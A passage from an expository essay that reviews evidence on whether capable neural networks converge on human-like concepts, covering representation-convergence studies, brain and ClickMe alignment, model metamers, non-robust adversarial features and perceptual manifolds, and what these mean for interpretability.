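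Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score only reached 0.16. This is about sixteen times the score expected by chance, but fewer than two of every ten neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models with one another, using photographs of places. The models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while the weak ones varied more.

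"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three pressures that could cause the representations of different models to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so a model trained on many tasks has fewer possible solutions. Larger models are more likely to be capable of expressing the best available representation. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions, which rules out many of the complicated alternatives.

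They also give a mathematical argument for one family of models, which learn to tell pairs of things that occur together from pairs that don't. In an idealised world, such a model ends up with a representation in which the similarity of a and b is, apart from a constant,

$$\log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Suppose red and orange each appear in 10% of scenes. By chance they would appear together in 1%. If they actually appear together in 3%, their similarity is log 3, or about 1.1. The proof assumes that pictures and text each preserve all the information about the underlying events, so the frequencies, and therefore the similarities, are the same for both. Real captions leave a lot out, but when Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together, first in images and then in text, both arrangements roughly matched the way people perceive colours.

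The colour result compares models with people, whereas most of the other evidence only shows that models resemble one another. Models could all converge on groupings that people lack. A faithful statistical model of reality would presumably separate the poisonous mushrooms from the harmless ones, so if the hypothesis is right, stronger models might become more like one another and less like us. Colour also favours agreement between models and people, because cameras record red, green and blue to suit the three kinds of colour receptor in human eyes. The images were therefore close to human perception before any network processed them.

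Huh and colleagues accept that their argument covers only systems that perform well on many tasks. A specialised system, such as one that predicts protein structures, might do better with shortcuts that have little to do with a general picture of reality. They also suggest that networks may seem humanlike partly because developers have tried to make them so.

### Re-tests of the evidence

Several groups re-examined this evidence in 2026. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from the size of the networks. Representations with more dimensions can look similar by chance when there are only about a thousand test items. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so networks with more layers have more chances to match by luck.

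To correct for this, they recalculated the scores many times with the pictures and captions shuffled. With s for the real score and τ for a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceed, the corrected score is

$$\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau}$$

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.07. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score dropped from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are near which, but not on the overall arrangement.

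Koepke and colleagues doubt that even this agreement is as detailed as it sounds. Ten neighbours are about 1% of a collection of 1,024, and in a collection that small, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the neighbour score for an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two models of the same type still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so agreement is still possible in the larger collection. The score for different types held up when the researchers kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection, but 1% of 15 million is 150,000 items, a very broad neighbourhood.

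On the original 1,024 pictures, agreement between newer language models and vision models had levelled off, even though those language models did much better on reasoning and knowledge tests.

The fall in agreement with larger collections matters for Olah's prediction because groupings that people miss are likely to involve fine differences within a familiar category. Image and language models agree on broad distinctions, such as that between mushrooms and cars, but nobody expected alien groupings there. The evidence that models converge on fine differences comes from models that receive the same kind of input. A blind spot that models share, or an ability they share and people lack, would also be hardest to notice among such models.

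You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, defend a broader kind of convergence. For each model, they linked the closest pair of items, then the next closest pair not yet connected, and so on until a single network joined everything. More capable models generally had a larger share of links in common, even after Gröger's correction. When the researchers also required the lengths of the links to match, agreement weakened and the trend flattened. A grouping depends more on which items are close together than on exact distances, so these results mildly support the hope that capable models will group things alike. Like most of this work, though, the study compares models with each other and not with people.

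*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on both the model and the test data, so the models alone are unlikely to explain why representations agree. It adds that there is still no consensus on what the representations are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the philosophical objection that a structure shared by many models needn't represent reality, since they could all have picked up the same spurious correlation.

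### Convergence that depends on circumstances

The convergent abstraction hypothesis makes the more modest claim that different systems arrive at the same concepts when they face similar data and pressures, and that the agreement may disappear when those circumstances change. The idea is modelled on biology. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because they all had to swim fast through water. Squid hunt in the same water but look nothing like them, because they lack the backbone that the shark's shape depends on. Agreement between a network and people can also be shallower than it looks, since an adversarial perturbation can make the network's concept of an apple differ from ours without visibly changing the picture.

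Today's models learn from photographs of things that people thought worth photographing, taken with cameras designed for human eyes, and from text about things that people care about. These shared circumstances alone could explain much of the convergence, without a single correct description of reality. Adding data from telescopes and microscopes would widen the range, but people also chose what those instruments should measure. It is also unclear whether any amount of data would produce one unified set of concepts. Physics uses different concepts at different scales, and physicists often can't derive one set neatly from another.

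If models resemble us because they learn from human material, then whether Olah's prediction holds may depend more on the source of a model's training than on whether the model has passed human level. A system that surpasses people at describing photographs would probably keep using groupings that people recognise. This would be much less likely for a system that learns by playing against itself, or from measurements with no counterpart in human perception. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts a smaller difference between the two kinds of system, so comparing them would be a reasonable test.

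### Assisted overseers and the case for divergence

Hubinger doesn't fully accept Olah's prediction that models will become harder to interpret past human level. Hubinger thinks this decline appears only because the prediction assumes an unaided human overseer. For an "amplified" overseer, a person assisted by AI systems, models might keep getting easier to understand, or at least not get harder.

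An AI assistant could plausibly explain a model's groupings to people when those groupings can be checked. It could look at what the model groups together, suggest that the items share a chemical, and propose a laboratory test that a person can run. If no such test exists, the person has to trust the assistant's explanation. An assistant as capable as the model it is explaining may have concepts that are just as unfamiliar to people. Much therefore depends on whether weaker assistants, which people understand better, can explain stronger models.

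In *Beneficial Misalignment*, Cheung (2026) argues against keeping models close to people, because similarity to humans is a useful sign of competence only up to human level. A robot that walks like a person is probably walking well, but a system that has to process information exactly as people do can't surpass them. Cheung would judge models by whether they produce inventions, cures and discoveries, and would keep similarity to the brain as a goal for research on the brain. Cheung is also one of the four researchers who proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is compatible with this argument if capable models converge with one another as their representations move away from people's.

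The claim that human-like processing limits a model to human performance is too strong, as the three looks at a photograph show. Cheung's main example is Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The estimated chance that a human would play it was 1 in 10,000. The move astonished professionals, and Cheung credits it with winning the game.

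Move 37 shows that a superhuman system can make a choice that people wouldn't make, but not that the choice depended on a grouping they can't recognise. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) suggests that AlphaGo may have detected a general pattern on the board that people had never thought of, and argues that people will need new words for such concepts. However, AlphaGo also searched through many possible continuations, and a deep enough search can find a surprising move using only familiar patterns.

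It is also unusually easy to judge a Go system by its outcomes. The rules determine who won, so nobody had to understand Move 37 to know that AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol. A clinical trial can similarly judge a new drug by its outcomes, though it takes years and may miss rare side effects. An employer who judged the job-applicant model by outcomes alone would have to wait ten years, and would never learn how the rejected applicants would have performed.

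## Object recognition models that match or exceed human accuracy

Olah's prediction implies that networks should become more like people as they get better at recognising objects, then less like people once they pass human accuracy. Some networks have now reached human accuracy on ImageNet, so researchers can test this. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared networks with monkey or human vision in three ways. In all three comparisons, the match improved with accuracy up to a point and then worsened.

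### Monkey neurons and a clicking game

Brain-Score is a public leaderboard of how well networks predict activity in monkey brains. Researchers show the same pictures to a monkey and a network, fit a linear formula that predicts each neuron's response from the network's numbers, and test it on new pictures. This is fitted alignment, with neurons' responses in place of people's answers. The neurons are in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects. Networks predicted these neurons' responses better as ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, where they explained roughly half of the variation, but networks with higher accuracy than that predicted them less well.

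Another set of recordings shows which parts of a picture excite the neurons. Monkeys fixated on many points around the same picture, so that each part in turn fell where the neurons respond, and the combined responses made a map. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) tested 135 networks against these maps, and the 2025 article extended the test to about 370. The trend reversed here too. EVA-02, a very accurate network from 2023, predicted the neurons no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019. The recordings are limited, though, to two monkeys, 14 pictures each, and electrodes in areas that respond strongly to faces, which are not an ImageNet category.

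The third comparison uses data from people playing an online game called ClickMe. A player sees a photograph and the name of the object in it, and paints over the parts that seem most useful for recognising it. A "student", usually a network, sees only those parts, and the player earns more points the sooner the student names the object. Averaging many players' choices gives a map of the regions people consider important. The researchers made a comparable map for a network by calculating how much its decision would change if each pixel changed slightly.

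*Learning what and where to attend* (2018), which introduced the game, found that players agree fairly well. The average correlation was 0.58 between two players' maps of the same picture and 0.18 between maps of different pictures. The 0.18 probably reflects a habit of painting near the middle. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared 84 networks with the human maps, and only 42 of them did better than a single average map that mostly marks the centre. The network that matched people best reached 38% of the agreement between people, and the most accurate one, ConvNext, reached 22%. In the 2025 comparison, agreement peaked at a network trained to withstand adversarial perturbations and then dropped sharply.

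Linsley, Feng and Serre compared roughly 370 networks with people on a version of ImageNet that allows for several objects in one picture, using results from five people who had taken the same test in an earlier study. Of the networks, 111 scored within the margin of error for people, and 4, all from the EVA family, scored above it. In the talk *Aligning deep networks with human vision will require novel neural architectures*, Serre (2025) gave a rougher count of 14% at human level and 4% above it, out of 367 networks. The exact numbers evidently depend on how one defines human-level accuracy.

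### Where the trend turns

The usual way to find a changepoint is to try every possible break, fit one line to the networks below it and another to those above it, and keep the break with the smallest total error. Linsley and colleagues name the network at each turning point but don't describe their procedure in detail. They drew their trend lines through the networks on the "Pareto frontier", which normally means those that no other network beats on both accuracy and alignment.

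A frontier of this kind would slope down even if accuracy and alignment were unrelated. If the best-aligned network has an accuracy of 70%, for example, each more accurate network on the frontier must be less well aligned than the one before it, because otherwise the one before it wouldn't be on the frontier. Linsley and colleagues also report that the correlation itself became negative, which is better evidence of a decline. In their abstract, they more cautiously describe alignment as levelling off and only "in some cases worsening".

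Agreement also starts to fall too early to fit Olah's prediction neatly. The decline begins at 70% accuracy, only a little above the roughly 65% that Serre gives for AlexNet in 2012, whereas networks reached human level in about 2020. If the decline began well before networks matched people, overtaking people can't have caused it to begin.

Linsley and colleagues examined whether the networks' design explained how well they predicted the neurons' responses. Among the less accurate networks, those with higher accuracy and more training data made better predictions. For the more accurate ones, no design choice, including size, depth, architecture and variety of training data, explained the differences in prediction.

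### What the networks may use instead

Linsley and colleagues suspect that accurate networks have learned visual strategies that are hard for biological vision to exploit, such as relying on background textures, statistics of the whole image, and even labels and watermarks. In the 2023 study, the neurons responded to faces, other objects and things that tend to appear with faces, but the parts of the most accurate networks that best fitted those neurons responded strongly to backgrounds.

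People can recognise most of these cues. Anyone can see a watermark, for example, once somebody points it out. The 2025 article calls the networks' strategies "often inscrutable", but the maps show only that networks and people rely on different parts of a picture.

Fel and colleagues consider two explanations for the drift equally likely. Networks may have become better than people at the task, or they may be exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet, whose labels contain errors. If they are exploiting shortcuts, some of their "superhuman" accuracy comes from predicting the quirks of one dataset and would disappear on pictures collected differently.

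### Training networks to look where people look

Fel and colleagues' remedy, called harmonization, trains a network on the ClickMe maps while it learns the ImageNet categories. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_1 \sum_i \left\lVert z(g_i)^+ - z(h_i)^+ \right\rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

The first term is the ordinary classification error. In the second term, g_i is the network's map and h_i is the human map, both at the i-th of several levels of blur. Using several levels means the maps have to match in outline as well as in detail. The function z rescales each map to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the plus sign sets below-average values to zero, so only regions of above-average importance count. The last term discourages large parameters, θ.

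Harmonization raised one vision transformer's agreement with the human maps from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4%. The gain in agreement mainly confirms that the training worked, since the model was trained to match those maps. Two tests of things the networks had not been trained on are more informative.

In one test, 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a picture contained an animal while only some of its most important pixels were visible. As more pixels appeared, the harmonized transformer's accuracy rose at nearly the same rate as people's, while the ordinary version needed more of the picture. In the other test, Linsley and colleagues found in 2023 that six harmonized networks predicted the monkey neurons' responses better than the best of the 135 ordinary ones, though they explained only 50–60% of the variation.

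A network can become more accurate and more human-like at the same time, at least in the range these studies covered. Fel and colleagues harmonized fairly ordinary networks and did not try CLIP because it was too expensive to train. It is still unknown whether a network could rely on the same parts of an image as people do and still clearly outperform them.

### The study that found convergence

In *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 630 models with scans of human brains and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The scans came from four people who had looked at thousands of photographs of everyday scenes. The researchers gave the same photographs to 594 vision networks, and captions for them to 36 language models. They used CKA to compare how each model and each of 180 brain regions arranged the pictures, then averaged the scores for the 5% of regions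 that matched best.

More accurate vision networks matched the brain better (a correlation of 0.53), and the relationship was stronger for language models (0.89). A logarithmic curve, which rises ever more slowly, fitted the results better than a straight line. *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, the version presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, adjusts for model size, which lowers the correlation for vision networks to 0.31. Accuracy therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in brain match that remains after the adjustment.

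The studies differ in several ways that might explain the disagreement:

| | Monkey neurons | ClickMe | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Linsley and colleagues | Linsley and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
| Species | Monkeys | People | People |
| What they compare | Responses of neurons | Important parts of a picture | Similarities among pictures |
| Fitted to the data | Yes | No | No |
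| Part of the network | Best-fitting layer | Final decision | Layers about three quarters of the way through |
| Trend drawn through | Best-aligned networks | Best-aligned networks | All networks |

The difference in species can't be the whole explanation, because the trend also reversed in ClickMe, which uses people. Fitting can't be either, because nobody fitted the networks to the ClickMe maps before comparing them. The choice of networks probably matters little, because both groups took most of theirs from the same public library, TIMM. The remaining possible explanations are what the researchers measured and how they summarised it.

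Much of the disagreement between Shen and colleagues and Linsley's group could come from how they summarized their results, and both descriptions could be true of the same set of networks. In an invented example, six networks have accuracies of 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%, and alignment scores of 20, 30, 40, 50, 47 and 44. Alignment falls after 70%, yet the correlation across all six is 0.85. Shen and colleagues write that alignment keeps increasing as accuracy approaches its limit, but they compared only a straight line and a logarithmic curve, and neither can rise and then fall. Linsley's group followed the best-aligned networks, where a decline is easy to find.

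The measures may also be sensitive to different things. A scanner pools the activity of huge numbers of neurons, and CKA depends mostly on the few directions in which pictures vary most. Networks could therefore match the brain better on broad distinctions, such as people versus landscapes, while relying on different details. I expect both explanations play a part, but neither study shows how much. Testing the scan data for a changepoint would be an easy start.

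### Similarity judgments

None of Linsley's three comparisons uses people's judgments of which things look alike. A model may fit neural responses well, or rely on the same parts of a picture as people do, and still disagree with them about similarity. Shen's measure does compare similarities, but it derives them from brain activity, which may not match what people say.

Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, compared 722 networks directly with human similarity judgments. The judgments came from BAPPS, a dataset in which people see a small patch of a photograph and two distorted copies, and choose the copy closer to the original. As ImageNet accuracy increased, agreement with people rose at first and then fell. Agreement was highest for networks with accuracies of only 20–40%, measured on small images that are harder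 to recognise than full-sized ones.

Agreement with human judgments fell modestly as accuracy rose. ResNet-18, with an accuracy of 52.0%, scored 68.5 on agreement, and EfficientNet-B5, with 66.3%, scored 67.2. An untrained network scored 64.3, and the ceiling set by human disagreement was 73.9. Kumar and colleagues found no relationship between a network's sensitivity to distortion and its agreement with people. This counts against the obvious explanation, that good classifiers learn to ignore the blur and noise these judgments depend on, and they leave the cause open.

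Some of the best-matching networks had trained for fewer than five passes through ImageNet. Shen and colleagues also found that resemblance to the brain came early in the vision networks they followed, reaching about 85% of its maximum a fifth of the way through training, while accuracy rose more gradually. The two studies' results differ for the rest of training, when resemblance to the brain kept rising slowly but agreement on distorted patches fell.

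There is little sign of a reversal for everyday objects. In the 2023 comparison by Muttenthaler's group, ImageNet accuracy was almost unrelated to zero-shot scores on the THINGS judgments. The evidence for drift in similarity judgments therefore comes mainly from distorted patches, where the drift begins far below human accuracy.

### Can people interpret the features?

*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, from May 2026, bears more directly on whether people can recognise a network's groupings. It studied six vision transformers, two trained to name ImageNet categories and four more general ones (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3). It used sparse autoencoders, which break a representation into thousands of features that are each active on only a few inputs. For a varied set of 559 pictures, it selected the three features that mattered most to each network's answer.

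Participants studied nine pictures that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps showing where in each picture the feature responded, and a synthetic image made to activate it. Some then saw a new picture and clicked where they expected the feature to respond. Others described the feature in words, and the researchers scored how well each description fitted the pictures and how much different people's descriptions agreed. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

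On the clicking test, where chance is 50, the scores were:

| Network | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet categories | 86.0 |
| ViT-S | ImageNet categories | 80.3 |
| CLIP | Pictures and captions | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | Unlabelled pictures | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | Pictures and captions | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled pictures | 71.0 |

All four general networks did worse than ViT-B, which is about the same size. According to the paper, this may be because they have developed "superhuman" features that work well but make little sense to people. But even DINOv2's features were far from unrecognisable, because people who had seen only a few examples could predict much better than chance where the features would respond. Making such predictions is close to the test of whether a grouping is recognisable.

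However, people were poor judges of their own understanding. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, which scored lowest on the clicking test and on agreement between descriptions. Someone who inspects a network and feels sure of what its features mean could easily be wrong.

The study found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance. Interpretability on the clicking test had a correlation of −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy, −0.54 with performance at dividing a scene into labelled regions, and 0.12 with performance at telling which parts of a picture belong to the same object. With only six networks, a correlation must exceed about 0.8 in either direction to be significant, so these results can't rule out a substantial decline in interpretability as networks improve.

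The strongest predictor was how small an area of the picture a feature responded to (a correlation of 0.91). The correlation with coarse similarity judgments was 0.84 on THINGS and 0.71 on the coarse triplets in Levels, though the latter was not significant. Relying on the same regions as people made no clear difference (0.14). Harmonization might therefore make a network rely on the same regions as people without making its features easier to understand. Training on coarse similarity judgments might do more to make them understandable.

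### Recognising images and modelling them

Another study from May 2026 suggests that a network's drift from people depends partly on what it learns to do. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, compared discriminative training, which teaches a network to name what is in a picture, with generative training, which teaches it what pictures tend to look like. Earlier comparisons usually mixed up the training with differences in architecture and data. Chang Ortega and colleagues kept those fixed and trained networks to maximise, in simplified form,

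$$(1-\alpha)\log p(y \mid x) + \alpha \log p(x)$$

where x is a picture and y its category. At α = 0 the network learns only to name pictures, and at α = 1 it learns only how probable they are.

An intermediate value of α gave the closest match to all six kinds of human data used to test the networks. The best value was 0.3 for the ClickMe maps, 0.8 for reproducing how people disagree about ambiguous pictures, and around 0.5 or 0.6 for the other four. It is partly unsurprising that the purely generative network fell short, because four of the six tests depend on naming a category, which it never learned to do. Networks trained only to name pictures also fell short, which is more interesting.

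A likely reason is that a patch of fur may be enough to identify a cat, but judging whether a whole picture is plausible also depends on the cat's shape. When pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the best mixed networks classified them by shape nearly 70% of the time, compared with about 96% for people.

Only one of the six tests, BAPPS, uses human similarity judgments. α = 0.6 matched those judgments best, so some generative training may counteract the decline that Kumar and colleagues found in ordinary classifiers. Chang Ortega and colleagues left modern architectures and larger datasets to later work and did not test the networks on judgments about different objects, such as those in THINGS.

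## Images that a network groups together and people do not

The comparisons so far used pictures that researchers had chosen or altered. To find out what a network treats as alike, researchers can also build a new image that produces nearly the same response in the network as a given photograph, then ask people what the new image shows. Such an image is called a model metamer. The name comes from the study of colour, where metamers are lights that look identical to people but contain different wavelengths.

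Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks that recognise objects and for networks that recognise spoken words. For images, the procedure goes like this:

1. Show the network a photograph, say of a bear, and record its response at one stage of processing.
2. Start a second image as random noise and record the network's response to it at the same stage.
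3. Work out how changing each pixel of the second image would bring the two responses closer, and change all the pixels slightly in that direction. The network itself stays fixed.
4. Repeat this 24,000 times.

The quantity to minimise is

$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

where A is the response to the photograph and A′ the response to the second image. If A were (3, 4) and A′ were (3, 3), the difference would have length 1 and A has length 5, so the mismatch would be 0.2.

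These networks process an image in stages, and each stage uses only the output of the previous one. Two images with completely different pixels can produce the same response at one stage. If they do, they also produce the same response at every later stage, and the network gives them the same label. A metamer made to match an image at a late stage therefore shows which differences the network has discarded by then.

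The match is never perfect, so Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the network's responses to it and to the photograph were too similar to be due to chance, judged against a million random pairs of training images. The network also had to give both images the same label.

### What people recognised

About twenty people took part in each experiment. They saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, chair or truck, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. For sounds, people heard a two-second clip and typed the word in the middle, out of 793 possible words. The experiments tested only recognition, so a metamer that looked different from the original bear but was still plainly a bear would have passed.

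People recognised metamers from early stages, which closely resembled the originals. Recognition then fell from stage to stage and was near chance by the last stages for all ten standard image networks. Most of the late metamers looked like noise. Recognition fell in the same way for the speech networks, whose late metamers sounded like noise.

Feather and colleagues found that networks trained without category labels did no better at the last stages, so the labels did not cause the problem. They also found that training networks on pictures with altered textures, which makes them rely more on shape, did not help.

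Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise, though still harder than natural images. This method alters each training picture in whatever small way most misleads the network, and trains the network to give the right answer anyway. Random alterations of the same size had no such benefit. Greater resistance to attack doesn't seem to be the reason, because among adversarially trained networks it had no significant correlation with how recognisable the metamers were (0.31). In a news article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Feather said that the researchers don't really know why the training has this effect.

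The metamer test also finds differences that brain comparisons miss. Of the first five image networks tested, three ranked first, second and fourth on Brain-Score at the time, yet people couldn't recognise the metamers made from their late layers. Across 26 networks, Brain-Score results did not correlate significantly with how recognisable the metamers were.

### Groupings peculiar to one network

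Feather and colleagues gave each network's metamers to all the other networks, which generally failed to recognise those made from the late stages of an ordinary network. If a patch of noise that one network treats as a bear contained something real about bears that people can't see, other networks that had learned from similar photographs should often detect it too. Across 219 stages of the image networks, the metamers that people found harder to recognise were also the ones that other networks recognised less often.

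So most of these groupings are specific to one network and don't reflect hidden facts about the world. Training on photographs doesn't determine how a network should respond to noise, so networks respond to it differently. People can't recognise the groupings but can easily check them, because they can see that a patch of noise isn't a picture of a bear.

People might have similar quirks. Nobody can check by making metamers for a human brain with this method, because it needs a complete record of the brain's responses. Feather and colleagues doubt that every recognition system must have such quirks, since better training reduces them in networks. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many of these quirks people have.

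If the quirks differ between networks, matching several networks at once should remove many of them. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, using networks rather than people to judge whether the images were recognisable. Metamers matched to the late layers of four convolutional networks (an older design that scans a picture with small filters) were recognisable, while those matched to one were not. Matching four ordinary transformers did not have the same benefit, so transformers may share some groupings that other networks lack.

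The search method also affects which images are found. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different method to find images that preserve a network's response. Its late-stage images were further from the originals than metamers were, yet other networks recognised them far more often. A search that starts from noise probably finds the strangest images in a grouping, and many of the others may look sensible.

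### Predictive features that people cannot see

Metamers show differences that people notice and a network ignores. Olah's prediction is about distinctions that a model makes and people don't. Adversarial perturbations are better evidence for that, since changing a photograph in a way that people barely notice can switch a network's answer from "bear" to "truck".

Many researchers regarded this as a malfunction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the perturbations often change something that really does help to classify pictures. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as how furry the picture is. Let y be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature is useful if, on average, it points to the right animal:

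$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robust if it still does so after the most damaging small change, δ, that the rules allow:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Suppose that furriness and some faint pattern of pixels both average +0.5 for dogs and −0.5 for cats, so each scores 0.5 on the first test. If a small change can shift furriness by only 0.1, its score drops to 0.4 and it still indicates the right animal. If a small change can shift the faint pattern by 0.8, its score drops to −0.3 and it indicates the wrong animal, which makes it a non-robust feature. Ordinary training does not favor furriness, because the two are equally useful on unaltered pictures.

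To show that such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures that look mislabelled:

1. Take a training photograph, say of a dog, and choose a new category for it, say "cat".
2. Perturb the photograph slightly so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. To a person it is still obviously a dog.
3. Label it "cat".
4. Do this for the whole collection and train a new network on the result.
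5. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and a restricted version of ImageNet. The networks' accuracy on the unaltered photographs was:

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
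| Perturbed, with each category always given the same new label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The result in the last row is more striking, despite its lower accuracy. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that relies on visible shape will learn to call dogs cats and fail the test. Yet this network was right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. With random labels, a network could still learn a little from visible features, because a perturbation can also change them slightly. Ilyas and colleagues cite an estimate that this accounts for only a small amount of accuracy.

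Unlike most metamers, these perturbations often work on other networks too. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the mislabelled pictures. The kinds that learned most from the pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's perturbations. This suggests that different networks pick up many of the same non-robust features.

Some perturbations exploit quirks of a particular network. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a counterexample by Nakkiran, who built perturbations that don't transfer to other networks and that a new network can't learn from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls perturbations that don't use predictive features "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights.

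The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so even the features that networks share may be shortcuts that work only within that collection. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) allows for such artefacts, but argues that other non-robust features are small patterns linked to visible ones. These patterns may look meaningless in a perturbation but be partly understandable in the picture they come from. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes non-robust features as noise-like and meaningless to people.

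*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use these features in their own categories if they could recognise them. They surely would if a feature distinguished poisonous mushrooms, but they probably wouldn't if it were a trace of how a website compresses its photographs, however well it predicted the label.

The mislabelling experiment is the best evidence so far that networks use predictive features that people overlook, which is part of Olah's argument. It fits the timing Olah predicted less well, because ordinary networks learned these features without first surpassing people. The experiment also supports the worry about oversight. Ilyas and colleagues point out that as long as a model relies on such features, no explanation of its answers can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people.

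### Small effects on people

People may partly perceive these perturbations. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could often guess how a machine would label strange or altered images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement was weak and fell to near chance after controlling for the choice of images and answer options. Many of the disputed images were obviously altered, so people could make educated guesses from colour or other superficial cues.

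Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used much smaller changes. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. For example, one version of a photograph of an omelette might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People had to say which looked more like a cat or, in other blocks of trials, more like a truck. Neither version looked like a cat or a truck, so the omelette itself couldn't guide the choice.

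The smallest perturbations changed each colour value by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. People chose the version that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to make the perturbations. If a perturbation either decides a choice or leaves it to a coin toss, it decided about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's. Larger perturbations affected people more, but even a change of 16 rarely made them misclassify a picture shown on its own.

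An effect of 2 percentage points could easily come from something trivial, so Veerabadran and colleagues ran several controls. In one experiment, they compared each perturbation with its mirror image, which has the same strength but no longer lines up with the picture. People still favoured the original perturbation. In the omelette experiment, people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on the question, so they weren't simply choosing the clearer or more distorted one.

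Part of the effect probably comes from faint but visible structure. People preferred perturbations made with transformers, which contained more edges, to those made with convolutional networks. On individual trials, people tended to choose the version with the stronger edges, though the correlation was only 0.16.

These results make it less plausible that non-robust features are completely foreign to human perception. But people who are right 52% of the time are far too inaccurate to pick out new members of a grouping by looking. The experiments didn't try to teach people the patterns, so they don't show how much training could help.

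### Perceptual manifolds and exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a different explanation of adversarial perturbations, based on how many images a network accepts as examples of a concept. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a category c, such as "cat", as the set of all images that it confidently puts in that category:

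$$\{\,x : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\,\}$$

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues sampled the "cat" manifold by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network classified the image as a cat with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this up to a million times.

They then estimated the number of dimensions in which the samples vary. One measure, the participation ratio, is

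$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where λ_j is the variance of the samples along direction j. With variances of 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. With variances of 1, 1 and 0.1, it is 4.41/2.01, or about 2.2, because the samples hardly vary in the last direction. A second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower bound when the dimension is high.

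For comparison, Salvatore and colleagues applied the same measures to natural photographs from each category. The participation ratios were:

| Network | Dimensions of the image space | Natural photographs | Perceptual manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
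| CLIP | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

The experiment with CLIP used high similarity between an image and a caption in place of the 90% rule. The manifold for a caption of random letters was about as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples from both looked like noise.

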